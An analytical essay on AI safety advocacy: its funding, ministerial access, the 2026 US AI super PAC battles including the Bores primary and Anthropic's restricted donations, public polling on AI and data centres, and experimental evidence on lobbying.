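After the Center for AI Policy closed, two of its former staff argued that the whole field paid for research and neglected advocacy. The center's executive director counted about three researchers for every advocate in AI governance. A colleague thought five to one was more realistic, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of all AI safety funding.

The funding estimate rests on several guesses. The colleague looked through publicly listed grants and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, by which he mostly meant lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups. Funders often leave political grants off their public lists, so he widened the range to between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field's finances suggested 2.5%. If the field spends $800 million a year, that would put advocacy at $20 million. But the total was also a guess, between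 $400 million and $2 billion, so advocacy spending could be anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

The staffing ratio depends on who counts as an advocate. The RAND employees who sent drafts to the Biden White House and the people who write CeSIA's private memos could easily count as researchers, so the ratio probably misses a good deal of private advocacy.

Some donors also have a practical reason to prefer research, because many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to a 501(c)(4). One reader of the estimate suspected that large donors with ties to AI companies were also reluctant to pay for pressure on those companies, though he thought the donors were sincere. The former employee doubted that profit was a factor.

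Election money has since made the funding estimate outdated. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation, said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is four times what the former employee thought the whole field spent on advocacy in a year. But the money pays mainly for public advocacy, so small groups that lobby in private may be as short of funds as before.

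### Meetings with ministers

The UK government's lists of ministers' meetings are a record of access. lgonza and a co-author searched the lists from October 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI. The lead department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held 314 of these, and industry outnumbered non-industry groups there by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. That ratio works out to about 244 industry meetings, so around 40 of the 314 seem to belong to neither group, and the ratio depends partly on how the two authors classified them.

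ControlAI had about one documented meeting with a minister in the same period, and none at the lead department. Its roughly 160 parliamentary briefings are not comparable to the 530 ministerial meetings, because ministers have far more power than the backbenchers and peers ControlAI mostly briefed, and nobody has counted the companies' meetings with backbenchers. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and that meeting businesses is part of a minister's job. The ratio is still good evidence of whom ministers hear from, and it resembles the 2023 count of senior European Commission meetings, which was about six to one.

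Britain's register of lobbyists provides less information. It shows that 12 AI organisations had hired outside lobbying firms, and that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had each hired three, but it does not cover lobbyists on a company's own staff.

In the United States, organisations that lobby Congress must report every quarter how much they spent and what they lobbied on, but not which members they met. These reports generally leave out appeals to the public, such as a campaign urging voters to call a senator. Advertising for or against a candidate is much easier to track, because a super PAC must report each large purchase, called an independent expenditure, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two. For example, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $212,520 of television and $209,269 of online advertising for a single New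 York candidate, with the dates and the firm the PAC paid.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework for AI in place of stricter state laws, copied the model of the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and shares a strategist with it. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake's advertisements focused on issues voters cared about and seldom mentioned crypto. Leading the Future likewise praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans.

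Most of the money for the super PAC Leading the Future came from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026).

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded the rival network Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Public First also has a PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future had been "the forcing function".

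After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. But Leading the Future spent more on federal candidates, according to the filings. Its super PACs spent $37.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on FEC data. By 1 December, Public First's two arms had reported about $26.4 million in independent expenditures: $18.5 million from the Democratic arm (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and $7.9 million from the Republican arm (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026).

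Public First may have spent the rest of its $63 million on salaries, state races, and advertisements about AI that do not tell people how to vote. Leading the Future also announced more money than its filings show. It claimed $140 million in commitments, but Citation Needed found $80.8 million in donations. Both networks spent far less than Fairshake ($166 million) or Elon Musk (more than $445 million).

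In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) tracked the spending until late October for the news site the Intercept, using FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. A researcher at Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI.

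Leading the Future still had about $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so lack of money does not explain why it spent so little on close races. But it would have had reasons to prefer primaries even if AI had been popular. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they cannot choose by party, so advertising may persuade a larger share of them.

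Leading the Future spent heavily on one general election race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose usually safe seat had begun to look vulnerable. Graham lost despite about $5.2 million in spending by the group's arms, some of it from Building the Future, a new super PAC that favoured data centres.

### Why win rates mislead

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won, compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). NDTV Profit published these results before two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate contest in Mississippi, had a declared winner, but the outcomes of those two races would barely change the comparison.

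The difference in win rates could arise even if neither network affected any race. Suppose candidates in safe seats win 95% of the time and candidates in close races win half the time, whatever outsiders spend. A network that backs 40 safe candidates and eight in close races should then expect 42 wins out of 48, while one that backs four safe candidates and 13 in close races should expect about ten out of 17. This mix of seats is invented, but it produces almost exactly the real results, and Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats.

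The national result also affected the groups' win-loss records. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer for a House seat in Florida and $740,000 opposing another Republican in the race. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Singer won the nomination but lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed in his primary. The race counts as a win for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First, but Republicans were losing across the country that night.

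A winning candidate may also take positions that disappoint the network that paid for the advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million helping Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for Donalds because he seemed to oppose federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Both networks could claim his victory as a success, though only Public First seems to have got the position it wanted.

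Supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway can make sense for a group that wants access. Think Big spent about $1.1 million on the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on his colleague Yvette Clarke, according to Citation Needed. Grateful legislators may listen to the industry when a bill comes up. Leading the Future mainly needs to stop or weaken bills, which takes fewer allies than passing them. The filings cannot show whether the spending led to access, because members of Congress do not have to disclose whom they meet.

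### The Bores race

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a wealthy, safely Democratic district in Manhattan. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent tests for frontier models, and planning for a possible "kill switch". In April 2026 he added a tax on AI to fund direct payments to the public. His main opponent in the June primary was Micah Lasher, a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Lasher had been policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both Nadler and Hochul endorsed him.

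Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Bores was the only candidate it opposed. Its advertisements said little about AI and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a Leading the Future donor. By February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

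| Source of money | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13–15 million, depending on the count |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people close to the AI safety field | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies, giving directly to the campaign | For Bores | More than $450,000 |
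| Former mayor Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million |

Lasher won by about 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

It is unclear whether Leading the Future's attacks defeated Bores. His odds of winning on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, rose from 10% when the network entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Some observers thought that the attacks had helped him by turning a local primary into a national story, and Bores said in February that they had been "nothing but a benefit so far". But he might have gained even more without them.

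Lasher's advantages may be enough to explain the result. He had the endorsements that mattered most in the district, and Bloomberg's $10 million exceeded what Leading the Future spent. When that money is added to Think Big's $8.2 million, the two sides had similar amounts of outside money, so Bores's loss was not due to the industry overwhelming him with spending.

Much of the money for Bores also came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported in its 10 June filing that it had spent $3.9 million on the race so far, so at least two-thirds of its spending came in the last two weeks. Polls in May had already put the candidates within four points of each other, and the final gap was four points, so the last weeks of advertising by both sides may have cancelled out.

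Bores's supporters may have cost him votes by making him look like one AI company's candidate. One reader of Transformer wrote that Bores would have been more credible without millions from Anthropic. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the race. A watchdog group said that DREAM NYC's ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

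Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue, even among Democrats. However, Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres and to resist the use of AI for mass surveillance, so voters who worried about AI could choose either man. The race tested Bores's particular message against a strong opponent. Lasher's local advantages are the simplest explanation of the result, but the margin was four points, so any of these factors could have changed it.

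Leading the Future had hoped to frighten other candidates, as Fairshake had done by defeating Sherrod Brown. Its attack on Bores instead mobilised the group's opponents. OpenAI employees protested, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary. In November, Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres.

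Other candidates may still have kept quiet about AI after seeing what happened to Bores. That would be the attack's most important effect, but it would not appear in any filing.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction two months later. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* had presented the money as support for candidates, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) had described it as a gift to a super PAC. Both were wrong about how the money could be used.

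Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First. The network looked like a match for Leading the Future, and that impression may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians that they could support regulation without losing their seats. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and said openly that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

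Education and electioneering can be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and telling viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell viewers how to vote, so it may count as education.

Restricted gifts can also let a group spend more on elections. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep election work below half of its total spending, so a group with $40 million can spend just under $20 million on elections. If a company gives it another $40 million for education alone, the group can spend almost all of its original $40 million on elections and stay within the limit. Transformer cautions that Public First Action might have to spend much less than half on elections.

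Most of the money that went to elections came from people whose names are not public. In the spring, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors other than Anthropic. By the end of September, filings showed that it had given about $15.4 million to the Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to the Republican one. That $23.3 million was four-fifths of what the two had raised.

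Leading the Future was more open in that its super PACs named their donors. But it also gave $5 million to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) with undisclosed donors, according to NOTUS. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the group's arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its leading AI policy issue, so secrecy damages its credibility more than it would damage that of most groups.

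People at Anthropic also gave money. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift, and Citation Needed's *Public First* counted $3.15 million from Amodei and five employees. Others gave directly to candidates, who can spend the money on staff and organising as well as advertisements. Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The company said they gave as private citizens.

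Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) replied that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In its July announcement, the company went further and supported giving governments a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, a power that could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

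This answers the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small companies. It is less convincing about large competitors, because a company gains when the law requires its rivals to do what it already does. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. It may sincerely believe that these policies make AI safer, and it may be right, but its donations cannot prove why it supports them.

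In a comment on Transformer's article, some critics who wanted AI regulation complained that Public First had funded Trump-aligned Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety and had alienated the left by entering contentious primaries. In North Carolina, for example, it spent $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and promised after the election to demand federal AI standards, so Public First had a reason to support her that did not depend on Anthropic's interests. But without the names of the donors behind the $23.3 million, outsiders cannot tell how much of the network's election money came from Anthropic shareholders.

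## Surveys of the public, voters and the field

Public First and Leading the Future both needed to know whether voters would choose a candidate because of AI. That is hard to measure, and most polls about AI measure the easier questions of whether people worry about it, whether they support a policy, or how they rank it against other issues. Someone can worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but still choose a candidate because of food prices.

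### Worry

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% called it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

In February, 63% already said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The 64% may therefore not be a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face two months before the poll, or to Amodei's call for a slowdown less than three weeks before it. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%, so worry appears to have either risen by one point or fallen by eleven, depending on whether they are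 counted.

Polls that repeat the same questions are better evidence of a trend, though even these disagree. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 and found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Gallup (2026), in a survey run with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Both results can be right, because people can be very worried about AI and still think it does as much good as harm. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% thought it did equal amounts of each.

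Campaigners who think the public does not respond to talk of extinction cite a much larger fall, from 67% to 36% in two years, in concern about losing control of AI. They attribute the figures to a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The Fox and Gallup series do not directly contradict this, since they cover only Americans and measure attitudes to AI in general. Fear of losing control could fall while people worried more about jobs or electricity bills. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* offers some support, reporting that voters who had to choose were more worried about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

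Still, none of the repeated American questions showed a change close to 31 points, so the two Seismic figures may have come from different questions or different groups of people. The fall also fits poorly with a survey of 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS conducted that survey in September, after the Hugging Face attack, so opinion may have changed since Seismic's fieldwork. Seismic's figures are weak evidence of a trend unless the same question went to comparable samples both times.

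### Support for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate it. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% chose "too little", including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The center surveyed samples of about 1,300 adults (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

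Support depends on what alternative pollsters offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. The institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, reports that mandatory standards also beat every other option it offered. Even when Fox presented rapid advancement as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten voters chose careful development.

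But the Fox respondents did not agree on who should be in charge: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A senator who supports a federal standard and a governor who opposes preemption could both cite the eight in ten. Such divided answers also leave politicians room to pass the kind of weak law Leicht had warned about.

The public also seems to want fewer restrictions on AI than the field's radicals do. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A ban on superintelligence would not affect most AI, so it may be more popular than a general halt. In September 2023, 63% of voters in an AI Policy Institute survey thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.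 None of these questions asked people whether they would accept the drawbacks of a ban, such as waiting years longer for a medical treatment.

Advocacy groups often pay for such polls. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the consultancy Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults, and the interviews ended on 5 October 2025, according to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence later that month. Sponsors can choose questions that suit them, but that does not explain the majority for regulation, which Annenberg also found.

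### Priority against other issues

People rate AI as much less important when they compare it with other issues. In January 2026 it ranked 29th of 39 issues, according to a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Later polling by the same firm put AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

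In Britain, where ControlAI was seeking a ban, the most common public concerns from October 2022 to June 2026 were the cost of living, the National Health Service and the economy (Office for National Statistics, 2026). The share of people who called employment an important issue rose from 31% to 54% in two years. Some of that rise may reflect fear of AI, but people worry about jobs for many reasons.

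Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that concern about AI is high when pollsters raise the subject, but that few people mention it unprompted. He adds that the unprompted figure is rising fast. A legislator deciding what to work on has good reason to give that figure more weight, because it is closer to what constituents will bring up themselves.

### What voters said in November

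The survey company SSRS ran the 2026 exit polls for a group of large American media organisations. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Over half said data centres were a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

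The headline of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) overstates this. Voters could name several major factors, and many who named data centres must also have named the cost of living. When NBC asked voters to pick the single most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, according to early results in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*. Health care, foreign policy and climate made up the remaining 15%. AI was apparently not on the list, so the results don't show how many people would have picked it. Wiblin's guess that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans is plausible.

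Opponents of data centres leaned Democratic. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

Much of that lead would exist even if data centres changed nobody's vote, because 76% of Democrats opposed them, compared with 52% of Republicans. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans all voted for their own party, the Democratic candidate would still win among opponents by about 59% to 41%. In the survey, opponents who named one of the two parties favoured the Democrat by 66% to 34%, a share only seven points higher.

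The researchers found that the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who already disliked Trump and his party may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. CBS described the election in its main exit poll report (2026) as clearly a referendum on him. Ballot measures avoid this problem because people vote on the policy itself. According to the researchers, voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres, including a ban in Ohio.

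### Data centres, bills and jobs

The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on quality of life, at 15%. Another 10% mentioned utility bills, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. One person in this last group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a large scale, so at most 13% of respondents gave that reason.

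In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In an August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025), 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Americans became more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

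Catastrophic risk still played some part in the election. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. Jon Ossoff, who won a Senate race in Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of extinction. CBS also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, so opposition to data centres and distrust of AI may reinforce each other. But a legislator could satisfy many of these voters by moving a data centre or capping electricity prices, and neither measure would make frontier models safer.

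### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

In June 2025 there was little sign that public campaigning had turned AI safety into one party's cause, as Holly Elmore and others feared it would. Almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, so the parties had moved closer together.

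Polls from 2026 are less reassuring about agreement between the parties. YouGov (2026) found a five-point gap between them on whether AI was advancing too quickly. By late September the gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points (reported in Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
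| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | AI will affect the country negatively | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Talking Points Memo, August 2026 | Opposed to data centres in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

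The YouGov and AP-NORC polls suggest that the parties moved apart over the summer, mostly because fewer Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The two organisations asked similar questions but sample people differently. A week before the AP-NORC poll, CBS and YouGov found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. The same pollster would have to ask the same question again to show whether the gap had widened.

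If it had, safety campaigns would not be the only possible cause. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and many Democrats campaigned against data centres. Trump sided with faster development, so any Republicans who followed him became less worried, which was the reverse of the case Elmore had feared.

More than half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, and neither party had won the public's trust on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. Democrats now have an incentive to win that trust. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power found that they had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). If Democrats make AI central to their message, Republican legislators may find it harder to vote for an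 AI bill, even one their own voters support.

### Why polls cannot credit the campaigns

Public support for slowing AI existed before most of the field's campaigns. In July 2023, two months after PauseAI was founded, 72% of the 1,001 people in an AI Policy Institute poll preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The widely covered open letters of that spring may have influenced the answers, or people's own experience with ChatGPT may have, since millions had tried it by then.

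Later changes in opinion have too many possible causes for polls to show how much safety groups' campaigns contributed. While those groups campaigned between 2023 and 2026, people also used AI more, heard about job losses, saw data centres planned near their homes and read about AI agents breaking into companies. A national poll measures the combined effect, and there is no comparable population that experienced everything else but missed the campaigns. Comparing people who remember an advertisement with people who do not is not fair either, because those already interested in AI are more likely to notice it.

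Legislators' attention seems to have changed more than the public's view of the pace of AI. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by the summer of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. A majority of the public already favored slowing down in 2023, so that majority cannot explain the increase. Private briefings could have contributed, as could voters caring more about the issue. Wiblin gives the most credit for support in Congress to the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but both came too late to explain most of the increase Segerie counted.

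Advocates can use a poll even if they did not cause its results. Nat Purser works on US policy for a group that supports mandatory audits. WPXI reported that she told the Associated Press in December that she had become more optimistic about federal regulation, partly because the public was more engaged. Private advocates can cite polls too, as CeSIA does with its French poll on "red lines".

### What the field's leaders want

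In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. According to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

The organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to change) and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 respondents.

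The leaders may still have thought technical research important. The question was about extra resources, so someone who considered research essential but already well funded would have chosen something else. "Advocacy" could also mean a protest or a private briefing, and "policy and governance" could include a good deal of research. The answers show support for more work on institutions, but not how much of that work the leaders thought should be public.

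The leaders also did not necessarily want more campaigns like ControlAI's. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to do more about people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, though those who expected advanced AI soonest leaned towards spending more. One respondent thought politicians and the public might find a human takeover easier to understand.

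The sample was also narrow. One critic estimated that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The same critic complained that the organisers had recommended reading memos about human takeover before the survey. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning among the groups whose views differed from the main circle's. Including more people from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised support for advocacy further, while including more academics might have lowered it.

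In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy had blamed a lack of advocacy funding. Both groups could be right if donors have money for advocacy but see few people they trust to run an organisation.

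## Experiments on lobbying, protest and messages

Experiments can partly show which advocacy tactics work. A researcher chooses at random which legislators receive an email, or which voters read an article, and leaves the others alone. Any later difference between the two groups comes from the tactic or from chance. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the American education campaign group 50CAN, recommends this method for specific tactical questions but says it cannot settle every debate among advocates. The main experiments on legislators concern issues other than AI, while the experiments on AI mostly test what members of the public think after reading a message.

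### Donors and meetings

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get meetings more easily. The campaign group CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet CREDO members from the local district to discuss an environmental bill. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

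According to a press report quoted on Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they expected ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5% when they expected donors. Under a broader definition of senior staff, donors were three to four times as likely to get a meeting. Donors very probably had an advantage, but its exact size is uncertain because the narrower comparison rests on about a dozen meetings.

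Most of the visitors were small donors. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), Kalla and Broockman suggest that large donors must find it even easier to get a hearing. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Offices may also have taken the word "donor" as a sign that these people were unusually active in politics and likely to vote. A later experiment with public records requests to American municipalities found no advantage for donors. But clerks who answer such requests have legal duties and no campaigns to pay for, so both results can be right.

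The congressional result suggests a way for AI safety groups to reach more senior people than the aides whom ControlAI mostly met in Washington. The method is risky, since the race in Manhattan showed that money from AI companies can make voters distrust a candidate. Kalla and Broockman also measured only who came to the meeting, and a senior official can listen politely without changing anything.

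### Lobbyists and legislative staff

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, studied what happens after an advocate gets a hearing, using four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. The lobbyists offered policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers found no evidence that this changed the legislators' public positions. Policy information from a nonpartisan member of the legislature's own staff did have an effect.

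A study of a small legislature may find no effect because it has too few subjects to detect a modest one. The staff member's success makes that explanation less likely here, because it shows that information could change legislators' positions enough to be detected. Legislators apparently discounted the information when it came from someone whose job was to persuade them.

Camp and his co-authors' result is evidence against the idea that private advocates succeed by explaining the facts well. It is much weaker evidence against Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them, because a legislator who supported a bill from the start and worked harder for it after getting a lobbyist's help would show no change of position.

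Advocates may therefore do better by informing the people whom legislators already trust. In Britain that could mean parliamentary researchers or the AI Security Institute, whose letter to Andy Burnham came shortly before he took up the issue. The result also gives critics of the Horizon fellowships a serious reason to ask who pays for congressional staff, since legislators may be less suspicious of advice from inside an office than of the same advice from a lobbyist. But the fellows work for individual members or committees, so legislators may not trust them as much as they trusted the nonpartisan staff member.

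*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) also used field experiments to study how legislators form positions. It examined staff briefings, group discussions and "cues", the hints legislators take from colleagues about how to vote. Cues could explain why ControlAI gathered signatures more easily once its early supporters began recommending the campaign to other parliamentarians.

### Emails, calls and district polls

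Experiments on pressure from constituents have had more encouraging results. In 2009 the political scientist Daniel Bergan published an experiment in which public health groups organised emails about a smoking bill to a random selection of New Hampshire state legislators. Those who received emails were more likely to vote the way the groups wanted. In an extract reposted by Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan suggested that phone calls might work better, because legislators say they pay more attention to calls and visits than to emails.

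Bergan later tested calls in Michigan with Rick Cole, on a bill against bullying in schools. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call from a constituent were 11–12% more likely to support the bill. The effect did not depend on their party, their gender or how competitive their district was. We can't tell from the two experiments whether calls work better than emails, because they took place in different states and concerned different bills.

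Experiments of this size also cannot measure an effect precisely. Michigan has 148 state legislators. If half of them would support a bill anyway and a researcher divided them at random into two equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more about a third of the time. Researchers can reduce this noise by accounting for each legislator's party and past votes, but the true effect in Michigan could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

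Both experiments compared contact with no contact, so they do not show whether legislators discount messages that take almost no effort to send, as the signalling theory of public campaigns predicts. An experiment could test this by having constituents send form emails about a bill to some legislators and personal letters about it to others.

Butler and Nickerson (2011) gave legislators better information about voters' opinions without asking voters to contact them. In 2008 they surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. The legislature has 112 members, so at most 56 received the results.

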